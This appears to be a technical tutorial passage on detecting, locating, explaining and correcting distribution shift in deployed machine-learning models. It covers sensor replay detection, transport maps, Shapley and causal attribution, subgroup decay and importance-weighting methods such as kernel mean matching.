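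To test whether the prompts have changed, a team can run each one through a text encoder, whose output is called an embedding. Prompts with similar meanings usually get similar embeddings. An MMD permutation test then compares the embeddings of earlier and recent prompts. When shuffling, the team should keep each user's messages together, as with repeated visits by one patient.

The encoder must be the same for both samples. If the team uses an encoder behind an API and the provider updates it, all new embeddings may shift even though users ask the same questions. The team can avoid this by running its own copy of the encoder or by recomputing the old embeddings for every test.

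| | Same answers to fixed prompts | Different answers to fixed prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Similar user prompts | No shift detected | The model or its settings changed |
| Different user prompts | The users' questions changed | Both changed |

When users' prompts have changed, the team should also update the fixed prompts for its audits. If 40% of a chatbot's prompts are now about refunds, a set with only one question about them is a poor test of the chatbot.

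## Faulty sensors and changing populations: locating a shift

A two-sample test can detect a change in the readings from a network of 25 sensors without identifying which sensor to inspect. *Feature Shift Detection* (Kulinski, Bagchi and Inouye, 2021) studies how to find which sensors are compromised when an attacker controls part of the network. To avoid detection, the attacker can replay a sensor's readings from the day before.

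The replayed readings have the same range, average and spread as real ones, so a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on that sensor alone has no shift to detect. But they no longer match the other sensors' readings. If a cold front arrives today, readings from the neighbouring thermometers fall while the replayed one repeats yesterday afternoon's warm temperatures.

### Testing each sensor given the others

Kulinski and colleagues therefore test each sensor's conditional distribution. Write x_j for the reading of sensor j and x_−j for the readings of all the others. The null hypothesis for sensor j is

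q(x_j | x_−j) = p(x_j | x_−j) for all values of x_−j

Suppose three thermometers measure the same room, whose temperature varies with a standard deviation of 2 °C, and each adds an independent error of 0.5 °C. Predicting each thermometer's reading from the average of the other two normally gives an error of about 0.6 °C. If an attacker replaces one thermometer's readings with earlier recordings, its prediction error rises to 2.9 °C. The errors for the two working thermometers also rise to 1.5 °C, because their predictions now use the replayed readings. All three conditional distributions have changed, so the engineers should first inspect the sensor with the largest change. With only two thermometers, both errors would rise equally, and the engineers could not tell from the data which readings were false.

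The test statistic is the average distance between the old and new conditional distributions. Kulinski and colleagues estimated it in three ways. One method looks for moments when the other sensors had similar readings and compares sensor j's readings at those moments. Another fits a multivariate Gaussian to each sample and compares readings simulated from the two models. The third also fits Gaussians but compares the slopes of their log densities. Since

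log p(x_j | x_−j) = log p(x) − log p(x_−j)

and the last term does not depend on x_j, the slope of the joint log density in the direction of x_j is also the slope of the conditional one. One gradient calculation therefore covers all sensors. A test took 0.04 seconds this way, compared with 1.4 seconds for the simulated readings and 2.2 seconds for the nearest neighbours.

They simulated 25 sensors in four network layouts and imitated the attack by shuffling one sensor's readings. If any sensor's test rejected after a Bonferroni correction, they named the sensor with the largest statistic as the one attacked. The table shows recall, the share of attacks for which the method named the right sensor, and precision, the share of alarms that named the right sensor. The first column gives the approximate share of the middle sensor's variance that the other sensors explain in the underlying Gaussian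 model, calculated from the study's mutual information values.

| Variance explained by other sensors | Slopes, recall | Slopes, precision | Neighbours, recall | Neighbours, precision | Separate tests, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.00 |
| 18% | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.00 |
| 10% | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.00 |
| 2% | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.00 |

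Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on each sensor separately found almost none of the attacks. The conditional tests did well only when the sensors were clearly related, because a replay attack on an independent sensor breaks no relation with the others.

Locating a shift can take more data than detecting it. In a simulated stream where three sensors were false and all sensors were related to each other, increasing the window from 200 to 600 samples raised the share of false sensors correctly identified from 21% to 70%, but lowered the precision of the alarms from 0.87 to 0.69.

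Kulinski and colleagues tested the method on real records of household energy use, gas sensors and COVID-19 deaths in ten US states. It did poorly when the data were in their original time order. With the ordinary threshold, the test raised an alarm every time, whether or not there was an attack, because the readings also change naturally. A threshold based on continuous blocks of past data allows for such changes, but the test then detected only 9%, 2% and 0% of the attacks. After the researchers shuffled the time order, it detected 96%, 100% and 83%. The method therefore suits stable systems better than seasonal ones.

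### Points, regions and movements

A classifier trained to separate reference from deployment data also shows how the data shifted. The analyst can inspect the points the classifier most confidently assigns to the deployment sample, which is how Rabanser and colleagues found the leaning sixes in MNIST. The analyst can also check which features the classifier uses. *Adversarial Learning for Feature Shift Detection and Correction* (2023) trains such classifiers repeatedly and uses their feature importance scores to locate the shifted features.

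Correlated features can make these scores misleading. If a new scanner prints a label in the corner of each image and also raises the contrast, the label alone separates the two samples. The classifier may then give contrast an importance of zero, even if the higher contrast harms the diagnostic model. The way data are collected can also mislead. In Trendyol's table, ranking columns by the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic would have pointed to the identification numbers, which Pullu and colleagues had not sampled at random.

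The MMD's witness function shows which regions of the data have shifted, rather than which features. It is lowest where deployment data are most over-represented, for example among old patients with high blood pressure. But it does not separate the two features. A plot of the function against blood pressure alone could suggest that blood pressure had changed by itself, even if the only change was that the hospital had more old patients, with the blood pressure usual for their age.

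Kulinski and Inouye (2022), in *Towards Explaining Distribution Shifts*, describe a shift by a transport map, a rule T that moves each reference point so that the moved points resemble the deployment sample. Many maps can do this, so they start from the one with the smallest average squared movement and then simplify it. A k-sparse map changes at most k features. A k-cluster map divides the data into k groups and moves each group by a fixed amount. To show how much detail the simplification loses, they report

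share explained = 1 − W(T(P), Q)/W(P, Q)

where W is the smallest average squared distance needed to move one distribution onto the other. A larger k usually explains more but is harder to read.

One study applied a map with four clusters to US census data from 1994, using age, education and whether a person earned over $50,000. Overall, the share of high earners was 20 percentage points lower among women than among men. In the map, the gap was largest in a cluster of middle-aged people with a bachelor's degree, where the share fell from nearly 100% for men to 38% for women.

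Readers can easily mistake a transport map for a record of what happened to individuals. Suppose one sample has patients aged 60 and 61, and a later sample has patients aged 61 and 62. The optimal map makes each patient a year older, but perhaps the 60-year-old left and a 62-year-old arrived. The map also depends on units, since measuring height in millimetres instead of metres makes differences in height dominate the distance. Kulinski and Inouye choose the features of a k-sparse map by the largest differences in means, so a replayed sensor, whose mean has not changed, would rank near the bottom. If the map changes only one of two correlated features, it can create combinations that never occur, such as an adult's height with a child's weight.

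For text, a description in words may be more useful than coordinates. A language model can read examples from both samples and suggest differences, such as "more questions about refunds". The analyst should then use other examples to check whether the suggested difference holds. A suggestion can pass this check and still name the wrong feature. For example, if the shift is an increase in refund questions, and these are longer than other questions, "more long questions" would also pass.

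A verbal summary of a shift can be selective, as Kulinski and Inouye's study of online comments shows. Their method listed the words that best explain the difference between non-toxic and toxic comments. They suggested that toxic comments target individuals more than groups, because singular words were more common in toxic comments and plural words were less common. But "people" was also more common in toxic comments in both of their main lists, which does not fit this summary.

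### Dividing a loss of accuracy

Finding what changed in the data does not show how much each change contributed to a loss of accuracy. Suppose a model is right for 90% of patients in group A and 70% in group B, and 80% of all patients belong to group A. Its overall accuracy is 86%. Later, the groups are equally large and accuracy in group B has fallen to 60%, so overall accuracy is 75%.

One can divide the loss of 11 points by introducing the changes one at a time. If the mix changes first, overall accuracy falls to 80%, so the mix accounts for 6 points and group B's lower accuracy for the remaining 5. If group B's accuracy changes first, overall accuracy falls to 84%, so group B's lower accuracy accounts for 2 points and the mix for 9.

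| Order of changes | Points due to the mix | Points due to accuracy in group B |
|---|---|---|
| Mix first | 6 | 5 |
| Accuracy first | 9 | 2 |
| Average | 7.5 | 3.5 |

The results differ by 3 points because the changes make each other worse. The share of patients in group B has risen by 30 percentage points, and the model is now 10 points less accurate for them. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, averages each change's contribution over every order in which the changes could be made. The contributions always add up to the total effect, and a change that has no effect in any order gets zero.

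The average divides up the loss but doesn't predict how much a repair would recover. Restoring group B's accuracy to 70% today would raise overall accuracy by 5 points, not 3.5, because half the patients are now in that group.

### Causal mechanisms

With more variables, the analyst first has to decide which changes to count as separate causes. Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021), in *Why did the distribution change?*, use a causal graph, in which arrows run from each cause to its direct effects. The joint distribution then factors into

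p(x₁, …, x_n) = Π p(x_j | direct causes of x_j)

Each factor is a mechanism that can change without the others. The method replaces old mechanisms with new ones in every possible order and averages each replacement's effect on a chosen quantity, such as the mean of one variable.

The flu example from the introduction shows why the direction of the arrows matters. Flu causes fever, so the factors are p(flu) and p(fever | flu). In flu season only the first changes, and the method attributes the whole shift to it. An analyst who drew the arrow from fever to flu would use p(fever) and p(flu | fever). Both change in flu season, so the method would attribute the shift to two causes instead of one.

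For the same reason, Budhathoki and colleagues argue that the conditional tests of Kulinski and colleagues do not explain why a distribution changed. Those tests condition each feature on all the others, including its effects. If a faulty thermometer changes p(fever | flu), then p(flu | fever) also changes, and a test may flag flu even though the frequency of flu has not changed.

In their case study, Budhathoki and colleagues used the same 1994 census data as Kulinski and Inouye, with a graph that has arrows from education to occupation and from both to income. They attributed nearly all of the difference in income between men and women to differences in occupation between men and women with the same education. This result depends on the graph, which they completed by hand. It omits family duties, for instance, which can affect both occupation and income.

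Sampling error is another problem, because two samples from the same population give slightly different estimates of each mechanism. Budhathoki and colleagues therefore first test whether a mechanism has changed, and set its contribution to zero if the test does not detect a change. This removes false causes, but it can also remove real causes whose effects are small.

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, apply the idea to a model's performance. They need the performance under every combination of old and new mechanisms. Most of these combinations never occurred, so they estimate the performance by reweighting labelled reference data. In the two-group example, weighting group A by 0.625 and group B by 2.5 produces the new mix with the old accuracies, which gives the 80% above. The method also needs labelled deployment data to estimate how the labels have changed.

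Ten mechanisms can change in about 3.6 million orders, but there are only 1,024 combinations of old and new mechanisms to evaluate. Zhang and colleagues use approximations for larger graphs.

Researchers tested the method on a model that predicts death in intensive care, trained on data from four hospitals in the US Midwest and used in four in the South. Only 250 Southern patients were available. The Brier score, where lower is better, worsened by 0.0366, and the method attributed 0.0108 of this to age. Age was a known cause because they had removed older patients from the training data. Adding older Midwestern patients and retraining reduced the loss by 37%, and worked better than retraining on the Southern patients alone or on both datasets merged.

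The method assumes that the graph is correct, that it includes all relevant variables, and that the new values also occur in the old data. Several graphs usually fit the data, so someone who knows the hospital has to choose the direction of some arrows. *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution* (2026) still lists a correct graph as a requirement of Budhathoki and colleagues' method. The contributions add up to the total loss even if the graph is wrong, so the sum can't be used to check the graph.

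### Searching for the affected patients

A small average drop in performance can hide a large drop in a subgroup. If accuracy falls from 85% to 83%, it may have fallen by 20 points for a tenth of the patients and not at all for the others. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, search for such groups. The analyst chooses a minimum group size and a tolerance τ. The null hypothesis is that performance has not dropped by more than τ in any group above this size.

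The method tests separately for two possible causes of a group's loss: a change in which patients the group contains, and a change in outcomes for patients with the same features. If either test rejects, a second stage searches for a few variables that could explain the loss. It lists every candidate explanation that the data do not reject, so a small sample can leave many for an expert to check.

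Searching through groups creates a multiple-testing problem. With 20 yes-or-no features, there are 40 groups defined by one feature and 760 defined by two. Testing all 800 at the 0.05 level would produce 40 false alarms on average if nothing had changed. If each group had 100 patients before and 100 after, and the groups were independent, the worst group would appear to have lost about 16 points by chance.

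A Bonferroni correction would limit the false alarms but would require much more data. To detect a fall from 85% to 70% in one group with 80% power, a one-sided test needs about 95 patients from that group in each sample without the correction, and about 340 after correcting for 800 groups. Singh and colleagues instead use a single test for whether any such group exists, which requires less data because it does not have to identify the whole group.

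A team that wants to identify a group that has shifted can use one part of the data to choose the group and another part to test it. The second part played no role in the choice, so the ordinary 0.05 level applies to that one test. The team must define the group before the test and keep all of a patient's visits in the same part. If the test detects no shift and the team tries another group on the same data, it has to correct for both tests.

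Even a confirmed group may only be correlated with the real cause. If a hospital usually examines women over 70, but not other patients, with a portable scanner, the model may do badly on these women because of the scanner. Retraining it on more scans of older women from other hospitals would then not help.

### Population change or a faulty pipeline

A shift can also come from the software that prepares the model's inputs. A music streaming service might use a model to predict which customers will cancel. If recorded listening falls, customers may be listening less, which makes cancellation more likely. Or the software may have failed to match customers with their listening records and entered zeros, though their behaviour hasn't changed. The recorded values can be identical in both cases, but the first may require retraining the model and the second repairing the software.

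The method of Leest and colleagues, mentioned in the section on chest X-rays, uses technical records, such as a flag for failed matches, to separate the two. It reproduces both changes in labelled reference data:

1. Compare the technical records to find which processing steps have changed. For example, they may show that age is now missing for 60% of customers.
2. Create the same fault in the reference data by deleting age for 60% of customers and filling the gaps as the live system does.
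3. Reweight the reference customers to match the new population, using only features that the fault did not affect.
4. Run the model on the altered data and compare its predictions with the known labels.

To estimate the benefit of a repair, the method repeats the calculation with one fault undone and everything else as it is now. In the earlier example, this calculation gave 5 points for restoring group B's accuracy, compared with a Shapley value of 3.5.

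Leest and colleagues added simulated faults to real datasets whose populations already differed. They used twelve datasets from TableShift, a collection built for studying distribution shift. The table gives the average error in estimating the model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, in points on a scale of 0 to 100.

| What the estimate reproduces | TableShift, missing values | Cancellations, missing values | Cancellations, outdated values | Loan defaults, missing values |
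|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, old score unchanged | 4.8 | 11.2 | 11.4 | 2.9 |
| Population change only | 3.8 | 9.5 | 9.0 | 3.3 |
| Fault only | 4.0 | 10.2 | 11.6 | 3.1 |
| Both | 2.6 | 6.8 | 8.5 | 3.4 |

Reproducing both changes gave the lowest error in three of the four columns. For loan defaults, assuming that the score had not changed gave a slightly lower error. Including the population change lowered the average error in estimates of a repair's benefit for every combination of dataset, fault type and performance measure.

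In a twelve-week example with five simulated faults, the largest faults in the data were not always the most important to repair. In week 6, matching failed for a large share of customers, but repairing it would have helped little, while correcting a wrong translation of payment codes would have helped the most. In week 12, restoring up-to-date listening records would have lowered the F1 score because the model would have missed more cancellations.

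The method missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the cancellation rate almost doubled. This fall occurred even without the simulated faults, and its cause is unknown. Reweighting can reproduce a population change only if the change appears in the unaffected features. It also assumes that customers with the same values of these features behave as before.

The main experiments also assumed that the team had identified every fault. When Leest and colleagues introduced four faults at once, the average error rose with each one left unidentified. A service that doesn't record failed matches could not tell the resulting zeros from real inactivity, and would mistake the fault for a change in its customers.

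## Reweighting old data after a shift: density ratios

A team can repair faulty software that causes a shift, but it has to adapt the model when the population itself has changed. The team may have thousands of labelled reference cases but no labels from deployment. Under covariate shift, it can still train on the reference cases by giving more weight to those that have become more common.

### Importance weighting

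Let ℓ(x, y) be a model's loss on input x with label y. In deployment the inputs follow q(x), but covariate shift leaves p(y|x) as it was, so the expected loss is

∫ ℓ(x, y) q(x) p(y|x) = ∫ ℓ(x, y) [q(x)/p(x)] p(x) p(y|x) = E[w(x) ℓ(x, y)]

Here w(x) = q(x)/p(x) is the density ratio, and E is the average over reference data. A model that minimises the weighted loss therefore fits the new population, even though all its labels come from the old one. Under label shift, the weight depends on the label instead. In the example of the clinic for the elderly, the share of patients over 75 rose from 17% to 31%, so each old case over 75 gets a weight of 0.31/0.17 = 1.82, and each younger one gets 0.69/0.83 = 0.83.

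The derivation divides by p(x), so every input that occurs in deployment must also be possible in the reference data (the support condition). Suppose 10% of the new patients are over 90 and the reference data contain nobody of that age. If the model is wrong for 5% of younger patients and 50% of those over 90, its true error rate is 9.5%, but the weighted average covers only the younger patients and gives 4.5%. Correct weights would average 0.9 here instead of 1, which is a warning sign, but many estimation methods remove it by forcing the average to be close to 1.

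### Kernel mean matching

In 2006, Huang, Smola and colleagues, in *Correcting Sample Selection Bias by Unlabeled Data*, proposed a way to find the weights without estimating p or q. Their method, kernel mean matching, minimises the MMD between the weighted reference sample and the deployment sample. With n reference points xᵢ, weights βᵢ and m deployment points x′ⱼ, the part of MMD² that depends on the weights is

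(1/n²) Σ βᵢβⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) − (2/(nm)) Σ βᵢ k(xᵢ, x′ⱼ)

Each weight must lie between 0 and a limit B, and the weights must average roughly 1. The resulting optimisation problem is a quadratic programme, which standard software solves efficiently. The same quantity is therefore used both to detect the shift and to correct for it.

With a kernel that equals 1 for two patients in the same age group and 0 otherwise, MMD² is the sum of the squared differences between each group's shares in the two datasets, 0.14² + 0.14² = 0.039. Weights of 1.82 and 0.83 reduce it to zero. Huang and colleagues proved that with unlimited data and a suitable kernel, the weights that minimize MMD² are the true density ratios. With finite samples the method also fits chance differences, so it gives uneven weights even when P equals Q.

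Large ratios make the problem harder. Even with the correct weights, the distance between the two samples' averages in the kernel's feature space shrinks only roughly as √(B²/n + 1/m), where B is the largest weight, n is the number of reference points, and m is the number of new points. If the largest weight is 10, keeping the first term as small as it would be without weights takes 100 times as many reference points. In *Analysis of Kernel Mean Matching Under Covariate Shift*, Yu and Szepesvári later derived confidence bounds for kernel mean matching and found it better than a simpler plug-in estimator.

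Huang and colleagues first tried kernel mean matching on a toy problem. The labels follow the curve y = x³ − x plus noise, and the model is a straight line. The reference inputs have mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5, and the deployment inputs have mean 0 and standard deviation 0.3. No line fits the whole curve, so the best line depends on where the inputs lie. With unlimited data, its slope would be 0.5 for the reference inputs and −0.73 for the deployment inputs. Over 100 trials, kernel mean matching gave a lower error than weighting by the true density ratio.

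A cubic model could fit both populations without weights. Accordingly, Gretton, Smola and colleagues (2009) report in *Covariate shift and local learning by distribution matching* that the method helps most when the fitted model is simpler than the data suggest.

In 23 experiments on real datasets, Huang and colleagues used a known bias to select the training cases. The table shows the test error for seven of these experiments. "True weights" are the inverse of the actual selection probabilities. For the first three datasets, the error is the squared error divided by the variance of the labels, so always predicting the average would give an error of 1. For the others, it is the share of test cases misclassified.

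| Dataset | Training cases | No weights | True weights | Kernel mean matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone | 853 | 1.00 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| California housing | 3,470 | 2.29 | 1.72 | 1.24 |
| Ailerons | 925 | 1.50 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Handwritten 6 or 8 | 104 | 0.54 | 0.5 | 0.16 |
| Survival after surgery | 90 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Breast cancer | 96 | 0.05 | 0.036 | 0.033 |
| German credit | 214 | 0.283 | 0.282 | 0.280 |

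Kernel mean matching had a lower average error than no weighting in all 23 experiments and was the most accurate of the three methods in 13. The gain varied greatly. On the credit data it was within the reported spread, and on the housing data the corrected model was still worse than always predicting the average. The true weights did worse than no weights in three experiments. A likely reason is that they are right only on average over many samples, while kernel mean matching adjusts to the actual sample.

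In seven of the experiments, selection depended on the label, which violates the covariate shift assumption, yet the method still helped. It also helped on 102 tissue samples from prostate cancer patients, where the training data included 85% of the normal samples and only 15% of the tumours. However, Huang and colleagues found no improvement on smaller datasets, and they suspect that weighting left too few effective training points.

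### Other ways to estimate the ratio

The domain classifier from a classifier two-sample test also gives the density ratio. Let c(x) be the probability it gives that x comes from the deployment sample. By Bayes' rule, c(x) = m q(x)/(m q(x) + n p(x)), so

q(x)/p(x) = (n/m) × c(x)/(1 − c(x))

If a classifier gives a reference point a 0.8 probability of coming from the deployment sample, the point's weight is 4 when the two samples are the same size and 40 when the reference sample is ten times as large. The probabilities must be well calibrated, especially near 1, because a change from 0.98 to 0.99 roughly doubles the weight, from 49 to 99 with samples of equal size.

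KLIEP, the Kullback-Leibler importance estimation procedure, fits a function ŵ(x) so that ŵ(x)p(x) is as close as possible to q(x) in Kullback-Leibler divergence. This amounts to maximising the average of log ŵ over the deployment points while keeping the average of ŵ over the reference points at 1. Least-squares fitting instead minimises the average of (ŵ − w)² over reference data. The true ratio w is unknown, but the average of ŵw over P equals the average of ŵ over Q, so the quantity to minimise is, apart from a constant,

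average of ŵ² over the reference sample − 2 × average of ŵ over the deployment sample

If ŵ is a weighted sum of fixed functions, such as Gaussian bumps, the solution requires only a system of linear equations.

The classifier, KLIEP, least squares and kernel mean matching all give weights of 1.82 and 0.83 for the two age groups. The methods differ on continuous data, where they have to interpolate between the observed points. Another option is to estimate p and q separately and divide q by p, but Huang and colleagues point out that a slight error in p can produce a huge weight where p is small.

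All these methods fail when the samples hardly overlap. A classifier that separates them perfectly gives every reference point a near-zero probability of being deployment data, and there are no points near the boundary to limit how extreme the probabilities become. For KLIEP and least squares, the estimated ratio between the samples depends mostly on the chosen form of ŵ. Kernel mean matching concentrates the weight on the few reference points nearest to the deployment data.

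Telescoping divides a large shift into smaller ones:

q/p = (p₁/p) × (p₂/p₁) × (p₃/p₂) × (q/p₃)

The analyst creates samples from the intermediate distributions p₁, p₂ and p₃ by blending reference points with deployment points, then estimates the ratio between each neighboring pair of distributions separately. Suppose P and Q are Gaussians with variance 1 and means 0 and 4. The best classifier tells them apart with 97.7% accuracy, so few training examples fall where they overlap. If the intermediate means are 1, 2 and 3, the best accuracy at each step is only 69%, and each classifier has many overlapping examples to learn from. But the errors of the four estimates can add up, so more steps are not always better.

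### How much data the weights leave

Weighted averages vary more than ordinary ones because they depend mainly on the cases with the largest weights. The effective sample size is approximately the number of equally weighted cases that would give the same precision:

effective sample size = (Σ wᵢ)²/Σ wᵢ²

If four cases have a weight of 0.5 and a fifth has a weight of 8, the effective sample size is 10²/65, or about 1.5 cases instead of 5.

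For Gaussians with a variance of 1 and means δ apart, the ratio is w(x) = exp(δx − δ²/2). Its mean over the reference data is 1 and the mean of its square is exp(δ²), so the effective sample size is n × exp(−δ²). The table compares this with the number of points needed to detect the same shift with 80% power, using the test along a known direction from the section on Gaussian simulations.

| Distance δ | Points per sample to detect the shift | Share of data left | Effective cases out of 10,000 |
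|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 78% | 7,800 |
| 1 | 12 | 37% | 3,700 |
| 2 | About 3 | 2% | 180 |
| 3 | Fewer than 2 | 0.01% | 1 |

Larger shifts are easier to detect but harder to correct by reweighting. At δ = 3, half of the deployment population lies above 3, a region that contains about 13 of 10,000 reference cases. Telescoping may estimate the density ratio better, but it adds no labelled cases where they are missing. At δ = 4, even the exact ratio gives an effective sample size of about one for every nine million reference cases.

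With many features, δ is the length of the difference between the means, so small shifts add up. If each of 100 independent features moves by 0.2 standard deviations, δ is 2 and the effective sample size is 2% of the original. If only one of these features is related to the label, weighting by that feature alone raises the effective sample size to 96%.

*Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (Jiao, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea when nobody knows in advance which features matter. Its method trains a network on labelled reference data to reduce each input to a few numbers that predict the label, estimates their density ratio with a domain classifier, and then fits a weighted model. If the numbers retain everything relevant to the label, the bound on the excess error depends on how many numbers there are instead of how many original features. For a smoothness index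 of 2, halving this bound takes 8 times as much data with 2 numbers and 4,096 times as much with 20 original features. On six datasets, the method had the highest average accuracy of the four variants the paper compared. But if the network discards relevant information, the relation between the remaining numbers and the label can differ between the populations, and the weights no longer correct the shift.

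Analysts can also correct only part of the shift by raising each weight to a power λ between 0 and 1. In the Gaussian case, λ = ½ moves the weighted data halfway to the new mean. At δ = 2, this leaves 37% of the data, compared with the 2% left by full correction. Analysts usually choose λ by weighted cross-validation or an information criterion. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) argues that the final prediction then ignores the uncertainty about how much correction is best, and proposes averaging models instead.

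### Tests based on density ratios

If P equals Q, the density ratio is 1 everywhere, so an estimated ratio can serve as a test statistic. One choice is the average of log ŵ over the deployment points, which estimates the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Another is the variance of the weights, E[(w − 1)²], known as the Pearson divergence. A permutation test sets the threshold, but the analyst must refit the ratio for every shuffle or fit it on separate data, as with a learned kernel. The variance also determines the effective sample size after reweighting, which is 1/(1 + variance) of the original. A larger divergence therefore makes the shift easier to detect but leaves a smaller effective sample for the correction.

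A different kind of test checks a proposed correction. Bordino and Berrett (2025), in *Density Ratio Permutation Tests*, test the hypothesis that q(x) is proportional to r(x)p(x) for a given ratio r. The hospital could propose the weights 1.82 and 0.83 for the two age groups and test whether they account for the whole change in the inputs. A rejection would mean that something besides the balance of the two groups has changed.

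An ordinary permutation test would be wrong here, because under this hypothesis the two samples come from different distributions. The new test therefore makes some shuffles more likely than others:

1. Pair reference points with deployment points at random.
2. Swap the points in each pair with probability r(reference point)/(r(reference point) + r(deployment point)).
3. Repeat many times to create a shuffled dataset, and compute the test statistic on it.

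If a reference patient is over 75 and the deployment patient is younger, the probability of swapping them is 1.82/(1.82 + 0.83), or 69%. In the reverse case it is 31%. If r is constant, every swap has a probability of one half, and the procedure becomes an ordinary permutation test. Bordino and Berrett proved that the procedure limits false alarms for any sample size if the analyst fixes r independently of the test data. Their statistic is a version of the MMD that weights both samples, so no single reference case with a huge ratio can dominate the result.

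One could instead resample the reference data according to r and then run a standard two-sample test. In one of the paper's simulations, resampling would keep only about a third of the 250 reference points, and this approach had clearly less power than the new test.

When the ratio comes from data, the analyst should estimate it on one part of the data and test it on another. Errors in the estimate then raise the false-alarm rate. In a simulation with a test at the 5% level, the rate was 5.5% to 9.5% for ratios estimated by least squares. It was 14% for a logistic classifier that could not represent the true ratio, even when the estimate used 2,000 points.

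Without labels, the test can confirm at most that the weights fit the new inputs. If the team has labels from deployment, it can apply the same test to inputs and labels together, with a ratio that depends only on the inputs. A rejection is then evidence against covariate shift, provided the ratio is accurate. Bordino and Berrett tried this on diamond prices after artificially changing how the price depended on the diamond's features. With a sample size of 2,000, the test detected the change in 67% of runs, so a wrong correction can pass it. Two tests based on conformal prediction detected the change in 97% of runs.

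### Weights in large neural networks

In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained a network to distinguish cats from dogs in CIFAR-10 and weighted one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs, but the effect had disappeared after 1,000 passes through the data. Networks with 17 different weightings agreed on 82% of the test images on average, about as often as networks that differed only in their random starting points (78%). Byrd and Lipton found the same pattern with a language model that recognises paraphrases.

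The networks had learned to classify every training image correctly. The usual loss, cross-entropy, then falls exponentially with the margin, which is how far an image is on the correct side of the boundary. A weight of 256 has the same effect on the gradient as reducing the margin by ln 256, or about 5.5. As training continues, the margins grow without limit and a difference of 5.5 becomes negligible. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) develops a formal theory of this effect. For a linear classifier, training ends up at the boundary with the widest margin. Giving a point a weight of 3 is equivalent to including it three times, and copies of a point do not move that boundary.

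In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, L2 regularisation, which penalises large network parameters, restored some of the effect of weighting, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. Stopping training early also preserves the effect. The paraphrase model usually trains for three or four passes, but the effect of extreme weights took over 100 passes to settle. Weights can therefore matter in ordinary practice, but how much depends on when training stops. Removing examples of one class changed the predictions even when weighting did not, so Byrd and Lipton suggest sub-sampling as an alternative for large datasets.

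In *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) traced the problem to the loss function. They replaced cross-entropy with a loss that falls only as 1/z for a large margin z. With this loss, a point's margin must be 16 times as large to offset a weight of 256, and this ratio holds as all margins grow. They trained networks on 4,000 images of cats and 400 of dogs, then tested them on equal numbers of both. They also trained networks to recognise hair colour in celebrity photographs with very uneven groups. With weights, networks trained with the new loss were up to 9 percentage points more accurate than those trained with cross-entropy.

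Weights larger than the true ratio worked even better. In Wang and colleagues' theory for linear models, correcting a 10-to-1 imbalance takes a weight of about 10³ instead of 10. *General Loss Functions Lead to (Approximate) Interpolation in High Dimensions* (2023) gives a related result for models with far more features than data points. If the loss falls as 1/zᵐ, a weight of Q has the effect of only Q^(1/(m+2)), which is the cube root for m = 1. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, early stopping improved results with both losses, and their loss was then not clearly better in every setting on the celebrity photographs.

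These experiments weighted classes or groups, so they do not directly measure the benefit of weighting inputs under covariate shift. In covariate shift, the right answer for each input is the same in both populations, so weights matter less for a network flexible enough to learn it everywhere. They still matter if the network is too simple, or if regularisation makes it trade accuracy in some regions for accuracy in others. In label shift, the correct class probabilities for a given input change, so it is a more serious problem if the weights have little effect on the network, although the team can still adjust the outputs with Bayes' rule.

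### Old cases with weights or new labels

The effective sample size is roughly the number of new labels that would be as informative as the reweighted old ones. In the Gaussian case, 10,000 old labels are equivalent to about 7,800 new ones at δ = 0.5 but only 180 at δ = 2. A hospital facing the larger shift could learn as much by labelling 180 randomly chosen new patients. New labels also remain valid under concept shift, cover patients missing from the old data and require no density ratio. Strictly, the calculation applies only to estimating an average loss, since training a model can also benefit from old cases that are uncommon in the new population.

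Direct comparisons are scarce. Huang and colleagues treated a line fitted to labelled deployment points as the best case in their toy problem. But a small new sample is not always enough for training. In the intensive-care example from the previous section, adding older patients from the original hospitals worked better than retraining on only the 250 patients from the new hospitals.

A team with a few hundred labeled new cases can train a model on some of them and the weighted old cases, then compare it with the old model on the rest. If the weighted model does no better, the weights may be too noisy, the old model may already have been adequate, or p(y|x) may have changed.
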